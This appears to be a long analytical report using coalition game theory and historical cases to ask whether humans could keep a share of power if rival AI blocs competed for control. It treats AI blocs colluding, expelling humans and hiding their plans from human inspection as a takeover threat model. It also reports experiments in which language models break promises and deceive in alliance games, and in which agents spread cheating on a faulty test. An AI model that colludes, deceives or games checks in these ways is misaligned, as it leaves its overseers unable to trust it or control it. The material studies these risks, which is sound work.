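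Cannell also disputes the colonial story, arguing that European powers mostly raced and fought one another for territory, and that indigenous peoples joined one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often those peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. Cannell did not claim they generally did, but replied that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of their choice of allies. This is fair evidence that strong rivals do not always unite against the weak, but much weaker evidence that they keep their promises to weak allies.

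Another commenter doubts that AIs would have the opportunity to conspire. Engineers could give a system one task at a time, with no memory of earlier tasks and no way to know who sent the current one. That might prevent collusion among AI tools, but it would not restrain a bloc that already held almost half the world's power and ran its own systems.

It is unclear why A and B would be transparent to each other if they had different owners, since a company has good reason to inspect its own AI but little reason to let a competitor inspect it. Any method that lets A and B establish trust could also help humans. If AIs could make plans by email, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plans. If a tool could reveal B's intentions to A, people might use it on both. This reply is strongest while humans still own the AIs. Independent blocs could choose to open themselves to each other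 but not to humans, and they might understand what they saw much better than humans would.

For now, nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do by looking inside it. Goldstein lists this among the reasons AIs and humans might misjudge each other, and adds that AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those in their training, which would include a war between blocs. But A couldn't check B either, unless the blocs had better methods than people have. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences would solve this problem for themselves. Less advanced AIs might form powerful blocs before anyone had solved it, and humans would then be at less of a disadvantage.

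### What humans can promise

Humans have long used contracts, treaties and courts to make promises binding, and their governments have records that an AI could study. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people and have something to lose if peace breaks down.

In the two-bloc example, these institutions would make human promises more credible than B's. A court could order a human government to deliver the help it had promised B, but it could not force B to pay after the victory, because B would be far stronger than the people enforcing the judgment. A court that bound only humans could still benefit them, because B would pay more for help it could count on.

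Elections weaken this advantage. Powell cites the fact that one Congress cannot bind another as an example of a commitment problem. If humans joined B and then elected a government that preferred A, the alliance could end during the war. A dictatorship would not face that vote, but a coup or the dictator's change of mind could also end the alliance.

Humans would also have to make promises to one another. Powell describes how countries can end up at war when factions inside one of them cannot commit to dividing the gains among themselves, even though a united country would have made peace. Some human groups might similarly block an alliance with B if they expected their leaders to keep whatever B gave in return.

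B could solve part of the problem by giving humans some of their share in advance. Suppose it transfers 4 of its points before the fighting starts. Humans then have 9 points and B has 43, so the alliance still has 52, and humans already hold about 17 percent of its resources. But humans could now take all 9 points to A, which would have 57, so the transfer reduces the risk to humans by increasing the risk to B. Smaller transfers over time would limit how much either could lose at once, but humans would still have to trust B to give them their share of whatever it took from A.

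### Who can talk to whom

The power indices assume that any group of players can work together. *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (Myerson, 1977) drops this assumption and draws a link between each pair of players who can cooperate directly. A coalition can act together only if its links connect all its members, directly or through other members. The *Myerson value* is the Shapley value of the game with this restriction. If every coalition either wins or loses, it is the restricted game's Shapley–Shubik index.

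Suppose, in the two-bloc example, that B has links to both A and humans, but A and humans have no link to each other. A and humans then cannot win together. B is pivotal in four of the six orders of joining, while A and humans are pivotal in one each.

| Links | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A–B only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A–B and B–humans | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
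| B–humans only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A–humans and B–humans | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Humans get nothing if they have no links, even though they still hold 5 points. If they can reach only B, they get half of what open communication would give them, because they cannot threaten to join A. They do best if the blocs can communicate only through them. In the three-bloc example, the same arrangement would raise the human value from 0 to 1/2, because no two blocs could combine without human help.

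A link here stands for the ability to make a deal, and being able to communicate may not be enough. If humans can send messages to A but neither believes the other, they have no useful link. The row with only A and B linked therefore describes a world where the AIs can check each other's promises but nobody can check a promise between AIs and humans.

Players can also choose which links to make. When only A and B are linked, each has a value of 1/2. B could raise its value to 2/3 by also linking to humans. But A and humans could then link to each other, which would raise each of their values from 1/6 to 1/3. This would leave B with 1/3, less than its original 1/2. If B foresees this, it will not link to humans.

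*Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) gives an example in which this happens even though including everyone would create more to share. Any two of three players can earn 60 together, and all three can earn 72. If two meet first, they will take 30 each and leave the third out. They could offer the third player 4 and divide the other 68, but once the third player joins the talks, the situation is "wide open", and all three can expect 24. In the two-bloc example, the prize does not grow when humans join, so A and B would have even less reason to invite them.

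Refusing contact can be a lasting strategy in larger groups too. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, describes a parliament with eight parties and 19 seats, in which a government needs 12. In one pattern of links, any two unlinked parties would benefit from linking if no other links followed. They refuse because at least one of them expects the new link to set off others that would leave it weaker.

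The order in which players meet therefore matters, and faster negotiation would harm humans most by letting the AI blocs reach each other first. Suppose that the first two players to meet make a deal, split the prize equally and stop negotiating with the third. If all pairs are equally likely to meet first, humans are in the winning pair two thirds of the time, so their expected share is a third of the prize. If A and B meet ten times as often as either meets humans, that share falls to 8.3 percent. If they meet a hundred times as often, it falls to about 1 percent. Humans could avoid this by making a deal with one bloc before the blocs had a secure way to deal with each other.

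### How reliable humans would have to be

B might prefer humans to A even if humans are somewhat less reliable, because they would take less of the prize. Suppose that B gets nothing if its partner betrays it, and that either alliance is otherwise certain to win. B gets 49.5 percent of the prize with A, and 83 percent with humans if they accept 17 percent, the figure that cabinet data suggested. B then prefers humans as long as they are more than about 60 percent (49.5/83) as likely as A to keep their word.

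| Human share of the prize | B's share | Lowest acceptable human reliability, relative to A's |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 90.4% | 55% |
| 17% | 83% | 60% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 74% |
| 40% | 60% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

If humans demand half the prize, as the demand bargaining model predicts, they have to be as reliable as A for B to accept them. They can compensate for doubts about their loyalty by asking for less, but if they were less than half as reliable as A, B would reject them even if they asked for none of the prize.

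How long each promise must last could matter as much as the share of the prize each ally demands. B needs humans to be loyal only until A is beaten, because afterwards they are too weak to do B much harm. If B shares the prize with A instead, A remains almost as strong as B and could attack at any time. If A has a 98 percent chance of keeping the peace in any one year, its chance of keeping it for 20 years is 67 percent. Humans who accepted 17 percent of the prize would then need only a 40 percent chance of staying loyal until the end of the war to be about as good an ally for B. If A and B merged into a joint successor, humans would lose this advantage, because A could no longer betray B.

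Divisions among humans would make B's risk greater than A's. Suppose two human groups, with 3 and 2 points, each have an independent 80 percent chance of keeping their word. B has 47 points, so it needs both groups to get past 50, and its chance of having both is 64 percent. A has 48 and needs only the larger group, so its chance is 80 percent. If humans were instead five groups with 1 point each, B would need four of them and have a 74 percent chance of getting them, while A would need three and have a 94 percent chance. Many small groups can be a safer partner than two larger ones, as long as they do not all change sides for the same reason.

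Humans could judge the blocs in the same way, and prefer a smaller offer they trusted to a larger one they did not. Each bloc would therefore gain by making its promises to humans easier to check, at least while it was competing for their help. If an AI could not bind itself in this way, how far humans could trust it would depend on its character. Experiments with language models offer some early evidence about AI character.

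## How AI agents have behaved in bargaining and alliance games

Researchers have begun to test language models in games where players bargain, form alliances and betray one another. The results bear on four claims about A, B and humans: that an AI would break its promises, that two AIs could make binding agreements by reading each other's code, that a winning coalition would shut out anyone it didn't need, and that AIs would prefer one another to people.

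These results are weak evidence of how independent AI blocs would behave. Today's models pursue whatever goal their instructions give them, and losing a game has no consequences for them. Rival companies also train many of their models on much the same text, so those models may behave more alike than rival blocs would.

### Promises in alliance games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate, then submit their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Meta's Cicero system reached human level in 2022 after special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play without such training.

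Four models each played France in eight games as a test of reliability. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's next moves. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi-K2, but it depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Model | Non-aggression promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
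|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The models usually kept promises to leave others alone but broke promises to help them. In the two-bloc example, humans would want B to promise both to spare them after the victory, which resembles a non-aggression pact, and to give them a share of the prize, which is closer to active help.

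Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with orders to support another player's units. The judging was also imperfect, since GPT-4o judges agreed on only 84 percent of the messages in a reliability check. Every model except Claude Opus 4 rated its relations with the other players lower as it captured more of the map, and this finding does not depend on the judges.

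Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a weak player could break up an alliance against it. They set up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But one small model, Mistral Small, played all six opponents, so the result may reflect that model's weaknesses.

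No people took part in those games. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) compared people with models in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Each of four players has a secret objective, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can make any deal in private, but nothing enforces it. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, with one person against three AI opponents in each game. Six models then played one another from the same starting positions.

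| | Humans | Average of the models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises of support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable than the models, but only the gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear. People kept fewer agreements than Gemini even though they rarely promised support, the kind of promise that models broke most often in Diplomacy. Gemini kept its agreements more often than the average model, but it also deceived its partners more often.

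By these figures, humans were 84 percent as reliable as Gemini. If that ratio held for a whole alliance in the two-bloc example, B could give humans up to about 41 percent of the prize and still do better than by sharing with A. But the figures describe single agreements. If an alliance depended on five such agreements, each equally likely to hold, humans would be only 42 percent as reliable as Gemini, so B would choose A even if humans asked for none of the prize.

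The models' rates also come from games without people, so they do not show how well an AI keeps a promise to a human.

When O'Neill and colleagues told a model to deceive others when necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 percent, and the share of agreements it kept fell from 71 to 62 percent. It also won the game more often, 33 percent of the time instead of 22. If a sentence in a prompt can change a model's behavior this much, the loyalty of today's models is weak evidence of how a bloc with different goals would behave.

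A model won 12 percent of its games when it could not negotiate and 22 percent when it could. This supports the concern that humans could lose their influence if A and B refused to talk to them, although the excluded player in this game was about as strong as the others and humans would be far weaker.

### Models that read each other's programs

In Tennenholtz's theory, two players can trust each other by reading each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names. With every name replaced by a meaningless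 string, it was still right 84 percent of the time.

That accuracy could be enough to sustain the deal between A and B in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 50 if both keep it. Suppose A keeps the deal only when it judges B's program to be honest, and it misjudges honest and treacherous programs alike 12 percent of the time. An honest B can then expect 44.6 and a treacherous B only 36, so B does better by being honest. B would do better by being treacherous if A were wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. A's error rate might be that high, because B could write a program designed to mislead A, which would be harder to judge than the programs in this test.

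Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs that played each other. Before each of ten rounds, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own new program could read the opponent's current one while running. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents kept adapting to each other, but increasingly by responding to what their opponents had done.

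This result weakens the argument that AIs able to inspect each other would ignore how one of them had treated humans. The agents could inspect each other without penalty, yet they still came to rely on past behaviour. But they had a long record to draw on, and simple reciprocity works well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A and B would have no such record if the first betrayal between them could end their dealings.

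Open code also did not force the agents to be honest. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceivers gained little from deception. But in a simulation where successful types became more common, populations of either deceivers or cooperators could last in the prisoner's dilemma. In a coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score displaced both other types.

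All of these games had two players, so they cannot show whether two programs would combine against a third. Real blocs would also probably see only part of each other's workings. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation increased with transparency among a fixed set of programs, which were not language models.

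### Whom a majority leaves out

The closest test of Riker's prediction is a three-player voting game in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One proposed a plan from a list of eight, and all three voted. If the plan failed, each group received a known fallback payoff.

In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, but one plan on the list would have made everyone better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game with two versions of the messages, for 24 votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, all by two votes to one, so every coalition was minimal. Each of these offers made one group worse off. When all three representatives had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

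In each of six further games, one plan was best for all three groups, and it passed every time. The models left a group out only when they could gain from it, as Riker would expect.

Any two votes were enough to win, so this game has the same winning coalitions as the two-bloc example. It supports the expectation that two of A, B and humans would combine at the expense of the third. But the votes were equal, so the game cannot show whether the others would prefer a player with 5 points as a partner or leave it out. No study seems to have given language models unequal votes, so it is unclear whether they would base a partner's share on its size or on its pivotal position.

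Related work has had other aims. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies agents that form teams to perform tasks well, with no rival to defeat. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) guides agents through a procedure for sharing rewards according to their Shapley values. This shows that agents can share rewards this way, but not that they would choose to.

Ali's second set of games shows that a veto may gain its holder little. A different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 games in which a plan needed all three votes. The plan that would have given the proposer the most points would have harmed one of the other groups. In every game, that group's representative first asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one only 6 times. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third groups. The second group's representative asked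 for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first group's representative offered 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in the same 60 games. Choosing plans at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans on each list benefited everyone. Humans who controlled an input that every bloc needed could end up in the vetoing player's position. They could reject a bad deal but would gain nothing if the blocs kept proposing bad ones. Stronger models may well bargain better.

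### Whether models favour other AIs

If AIs preferred one another to people, A and B might ally even when humans offered better terms. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested for such a preference. Models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and the other by an AI, for 109 products. They also chose between human-written and AI-written abstracts for 100 scientific papers. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because some models tended to pick whichever came first.

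| Who chose | AI-written product descriptions chosen | AI-written abstracts chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

GPT-4 wrote the AI versions in this table. People also tended to prefer its abstracts, which may simply have been better. The product descriptions are stronger evidence of bias, because people preferred the human versions and most of the models did not. But the human comparison was small, and the assistants were not real customers.

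Nobody told the models who had written each text, so they were responding to style, not showing loyalty to other AIs. Humans could get around this by having an AI write their offers. A bloc might also react less to style when choosing a wartime ally, since it would have much more information than a short description provides.

A preference for AI writing would also not necessarily unite A and B. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or other models. This self-preference bias ranged from 68 to 88 percent. If B's model had the same bias, it might rate A's written offers lower than its own, as it would humans' offers.

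Models also seem to favour others from the same company. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes an elimination contest based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven AI players with anonymous names talk in private and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five losers then choose a winner from the last two. Over 999 games with 49 models, a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from a model by the same developer than from a model by another developer. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, but for Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

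Since the names revealed nothing, the voters were probably responding to how the finalists wrote or played. If A and B came from the same developer, a similar affinity could lead them to ally and hurt humans in the two-bloc example. If they came from different developers, that affinity would give them no particular reason to ally. In the three-bloc example, it might influence which two blocs combined.

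### Habits that spread without an agreement

AIs might also come to treat humans badly without conspiring, if one started and others copied it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents, using 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade.

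Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that could see each other's earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when they saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents can also learn a working method from earlier submissions, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

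Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after that agent cheated, 11 percent of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

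In Ruthenis's colonial story, the strong powers negotiate before they turn on the tribe, but Vaid's agents never made such an agreement. Similarly, B might break a promise to humans without any agreement with A, because A had broken one and suffered nothing for it. The first unpunished betrayal would then endanger humans beyond the harm it did directly, so they would have reason to protest publicly even if they could not punish A.

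The comparison has limits. The agents in each network were copies of one model working on a shared task, so the experiment is better evidence of how a habit might spread within a bloc than of how rivals might copy each other. Cheating on a faulty test is also much less serious than betraying an ally. The habit was neither universal nor permanent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the networks' second problem.

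Humans could not judge a bloc by testing one of its members in isolation. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or reverse the preferences each model has alone. These effects depended on the number of models in ways that were hard to predict. A bloc might therefore break its promises even if a member model had kept its own in every test.

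## What happens to the weakest partner after victory

If humans helped B defeat A, the partners would lose the enemy that had brought them together. Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* that the winners of a total war soon quarrel. Once they have eliminated the enemy, their coalition contains every remaining player, so its members can gain only at one another's expense.

Riker drew this conclusion from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. The Napoleonic case partly supports him. In January 1815, nine months after Napoleon's first abdication, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia, their allies in the war. But Napoleon escaped from exile less than two months later, and the four victors joined forces against him again.

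### How often winners turn on each other

Three wars are too few to establish a rule. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other. If falling out means war, Riker's claim holds in 46 percent of cases.

That figure could understate the danger to humans. A partner with 5 points might lose everything without the conflict counting as a war, because it could not fight back hard enough. The count also doesn't show whether the weakest members fared worse than the others.

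Phillips and Wolford use a model in which power shifts among the winners to explain why some coalitions last and others are fragile. A partner that is gaining strength has reason to abandon the postwar settlement. If the defeated side is still powerful and wants revenge, however, the winners still need one another, and their promises become more credible. Phillips and Wolford find the same pattern in data on wars between former partners, where shifting power raises the risk of war only if the defeated side is not too strong. Napoleon's return fits this explanation well.

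Humans allied with B would therefore be safest if A were beaten but not destroyed. In the two-bloc example, they would lose their leverage over B well before A's final defeat. If B and humans suffered no losses, B's 47 points would exceed the combined total of A and humans once A fell below 42, a loss of only about an eighth of A's strength.

Ancient Rome provides a well-documented case of what can happen to the weakest partner. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took power together in 43 BC, and Antony and Octavian defeated Julius Caesar's assassins the following year. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes Antony and Octavian as about equally powerful and Lepidus as clearly the weakest. Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian then fought and defeated Antony.

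Lepidus's soldiers had deserted to Octavian, so Octavian could remove him with little fighting. Lepidus lost his army and provinces but kept his life and his post as Rome's chief priest. Antony lost a possible ally against a rival who was about as strong as he was. In the two-bloc example, B would make the same mistake if it let A get rid of humans, because it would then have to face A alone.

### A world where nobody can make a binding promise

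*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models players who foresee such dangers. In the model, any group with more than half of the remaining weight can expel everyone else. The survivors then face the same situation, and nobody can make a binding promise about what they will do next. Expelled players get nothing. Those left when the expulsions stop divide the prize in proportion to their weights, so each player wants the smallest final coalition that includes it.

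When two players have unequal weight, the stronger expels the weaker. Three players can stay together if none of them outweighs the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses to take part because the stronger would expel it next.

For larger groups, Acemoglu and colleagues apply the same reasoning repeatedly. They call a coalition *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. The rule has three steps:

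1. A single player is self-enforcing.
2. To test a larger coalition, list every smaller group inside it that has more than half of its weight. If any of those groups is self-enforcing, the larger coalition is not. Otherwise it is.
3. If the coalition of all players is self-enforcing, nobody is expelled. If it isn't, the survivors are the self-enforcing group with the smallest combined weight among those that hold more than half of the total.

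They prove that this rule always gives exactly one answer, provided that no two groups have the same combined weight.

| Weights | Self-enforcing groups of three | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | None | All four |

When four players have weights of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the group expels its strongest member. The player with 10 outweighs any two of the others combined, so nobody dares to ally with it, and the other three have 12 points together, enough to expel it. With weights of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the group expels its weakest member. Every group of three that includes the weakest player has one member who outweighs the other two combined. For example, 10 outweighs 2 and 7. The remaining three can trust one another enough because 4 and 7 together outweigh 10.

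Weakness alone does not determine whether a player survives. Polborn and Polborn give an example of four players with 3, 7, 11 and 20 points. If the weakest player's 3 points disappeared, the player with 20 would outweigh the other two, who have 18 together. The weakest player survives because the middle players need it to keep the strongest from taking over.

### Purges in the Soviet leadership

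Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the Politburo, the committee that led the Soviet Communist Party. Promises of safety meant little there. Between 1919 and 1952, 40 people joined the Politburo, and it decided to execute 17 of them.

Their example has five members with weights of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. All five can stay, because every smaller group with a majority contains somebody who could later be expelled. If the member with weight 20 dies, the three weakest expel the member with weight 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the events after Stalin's death in March 1953. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security services, seemed the most powerful of the remaining leaders, but his colleagues arrested him within four months and later had him executed.

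If one of the four smaller members dies instead, the member with 20 outweighs all the others and can expel them. Acemoglu and colleagues see a parallel in the executions that followed the suicides of two senior Soviet leaders in the 1930s. These comparisons show how a death can upset a balance, but they are a weak test of the theory because nobody measured the leaders' power beforehand, and different weights would have given a different prediction.

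The earlier struggle after Lenin's death in 1924 fits the theory less well. As Polborn and Polborn recount, Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. He then expelled those two from the leadership with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stood aside. Stalin removed Trotsky next, and by 1930 he had also turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky.

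In the 2008 model, players who would be expelled later refuse to help with the first expulsion, so anyone who survives the first expulsion stays. Stalin's allies helped him anyway. They may have misjudged him, or they may have thought they had a fair chance of beating him later. Humans who joined an AI bloc could also misjudge their partners or overestimate their own chances against them.

### How humans could survive without being pivotal

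In the two-bloc example, no player outweighs the other two, so all three survive and humans keep 5 percent. Humans won't help B expel A, because B would then expel them. To protect itself, B won't help A expel humans, because A has one point more than B and would expel B next.

The three-bloc example gives a more surprising result. The table lists every coalition with a majority, apart from the coalition of all four players.

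| Coalition | Combined weight | Strongest member against the rest | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62 | 32 against 30 | No |
| A and C | 63 | 33 against 30 | No |
| B and C | 65 | 33 against 32 | No |
| A, B and humans | 67 | 32 against 35 | Yes |
| A, C and humans | 68 | 33 against 35 | Yes |
| B, C and humans | 70 | 33 against 37 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 95 | 33 against 62 | Yes |

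The smallest self-enforcing coalition is A, B and humans, with 67 points. They expel C, the strongest bloc, and humans get 5/67 of the prize, or 7.5 percent. Under Riker's principle, A and B would win by themselves and leave humans with nothing.

Humans survive here even though their power index is 0. A and B can beat C without them, but if A and B were the only survivors, B would then expel A by 32 to 30. With humans still there, A and humans together have 35 points against B's 32. A therefore accepts 44.8 percent of the prize instead of 48.4 to avoid losing all of it.

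Humans are useful in this way only if they outweigh the gap between the two blocs they would join. In the three-bloc example, the smallest gap is 1 point, between B and C, and the gap between A and B is 2. If humans had 1.5 points and the blocs' weights stayed the same, humans could still protect B from C but could no longer protect A from B. B, C and humans would then survive, and A would be out. With less than 1 point, humans could protect nobody, and the three blocs would expel them.

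The blocs also keep one another and expel humans when the weights are 30, 32, 37 and 1. The smallest gap between blocs is 2, so a human share of 1 is too small to restrain any of them. A share of 5 can also be too small. If the blocs had 20, 32 and 43 points, the smallest gap would be 11, and they would again expel humans.

Humans need blocs that are close in strength but not equal. If A and B each had exactly 47.5 points, neither could expel the other, and together they could safely expel humans.

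A bloc might create that equality on purpose. Polborn and Polborn mention that Fan (2019) extends the 2008 model to let players make an alliance credible by destroying some of their own power. In the two-bloc example, A could destroy one point so that both blocs had 47. They could then expel humans and take half the prize each, instead of 48 and 47 percent. In the three-bloc example, B could reassure A by destroying 2 points. The sacrifice would work only if the other bloc could verify it and neither later pulled ahead.

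Humans might be able to protect themselves if winners could seize part of a victim's resources, as they can in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Polborn and Polborn report that stability in that model requires one player to hold exactly half of all resources. In the two-bloc example, humans could bring this about by giving 2 of their 5 points to A, which would leave A with 50, B with 47 and humans with 3. A could not win alone, and B would have a strong incentive to stop it from gaining another point. B and humans would have only 50 points together, so they could not attack A.

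### Who can make binding promises

The position of humans changes if some players can commit not to expel one another. In this table, the survivors share the prize in proportion to their weights.

| Who can make binding promises | Survivors in the two-bloc example | Human share | Survivors in the three-bloc example | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B and humans | 5% | A, B and humans | 7.5% |
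| Everyone | B and humans | 9.6% | A and B | 0 |
| Only AI blocs, to one another | A and B | 0 | A and B | 0 |

The results for a world without binding promises follow from the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues, which applies because no two groups in either example have the same combined weight. The other results come from an extension made for this report, in which a coalition also counts as self-enforcing if all its members can make binding promises to one another. The same rule is then applied.

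If everyone can make binding promises, the players no longer have to worry about a second expulsion, so the smallest winning coalition forms, as in Riker's theory. In the two-bloc example, this nearly doubles the human share. In the three-bloc example, A no longer needs humans to protect it from B, because B's promise already protects it.

Humans lose in both examples if only the AI blocs can make binding commitments, because A and B can then rely on each other but humans cannot rely on either. If A and B merged into a joint successor, as Ruthenis suggests, the effect would be the same.

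A method that let everyone make reliable promises would therefore help humans only if they were already pivotal. In the three-bloc example, humans depend on A's fear of B, so anything that removed this fear would harm them. Early AI blocs might be unable to trust anyone, as the 2008 model assumes, but later learn to trust one another. In that case, humans could survive the first period and be expelled in the second.

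### When the weaker side can win

All of these results assume that the heavier side always wins. Polborn and Polborn replace that assumption with a contest success function, in which attackers with combined weight *a* beat defenders with combined weight *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α). The larger α is, the more a small lead counts, and as α grows without limit, the model approaches the 2008 one. They also let a single player start a war, which the others may join or stay out of.

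In the basic model, fighting continues until only one player remains, unless α is exactly 1. A weaker partner may still join an attack, because it has some chance of winning the fight that follows. In the two-bloc example, this matters most for B, which gets 47 percent if nobody fights and protects humans only because it would lose to A without them. If chance affects who wins, A's one-point lead no longer guarantees victory, and B might do better by helping A expel humans and then fighting A.

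| Value of α | A's chance of beating B alone | B's chance of taking everything if it first helps expel humans | Does B gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.1% | 48.8% | Yes |
| 5 | 52.6% | 47.4% | Yes |
| 6 | 53.2% | 46.8% | No |
| No limit (heavier side always wins) | 100% | 0 | No |

A gains from this plan at every value in the table. Humans could try to prevent it by allying with B first, but they would gain nothing. When α is 2, B and humans have a 54 percent chance of beating A. If they win, humans then have about a 1 percent chance of beating B, which leaves them a 0.6 percent chance of surviving both fights.

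The three-bloc example has the same weakness. After C is expelled, A has 44.8 percent of the remaining weight. When α is 2, A could expect 46.5 percent by joining B against the humans and then fighting B, so A would no longer want to keep the humans.

Larger values of α don't make humans safe either. Suppose α is 20 and B attacks A unilaterally. Humans can stay out and then face the winner, probably A, or they can help B and, if they win, face B, which is slightly weaker than A. They do a little better by helping. B and humans then win 83 percent of the time, and B is almost certain to expel humans afterwards. When α is between about 6 and 18, A gains by attacking B, and humans do best to stay out and face the winner. In the two-bloc example, some player would therefore gain from breaking the peace at every finite value of α above 1.

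Polborn and Polborn similarly find, more generally, that most ways of dividing power among three players are unstable, and that practically none are stable once α passes 20. The peace in the 2008 model depends partly on the rule that an expulsion needs a majority. If B can start a war alone, humans can no longer prevent it by refusing to help plan it.

This is a serious objection to relying on distrust between A and B, but it is weaker if the blocs dislike risk. When α is 2, B would give up a certain 47 percent for a 48.8 percent chance of everything, and would otherwise be eliminated. Only a bloc almost indifferent to risk would accept that for an expected gain of 1.8 points. Polborn and Polborn agree that risk aversion would probably make peace more stable. They also leave out settlements, in which one player pays another not to attack.

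### The cost of fighting

War between two strong blocs could destroy much of what they were fighting over, and neither the 2008 model nor the basic version by Polborn and Polborn includes that loss. Polborn and Polborn show that destructive wars can endanger the weakest player, although one might expect them to protect everybody.

In their example, the players have weights of 10, 40 and 50, and α is 2.2. If fighting destroys none of the prize, nobody attacks. Suppose instead that each battle destroys part of the prize, and more of it when the sides are evenly matched. Under their formula, a war between the two strongest players would destroy about 38 percent of the prize, so they would not fight each other if they were the only ones left. An attack by the strongest on the weakest would destroy only about 3 percent. The strongest therefore attacks the weakest, and the middle player stays out.

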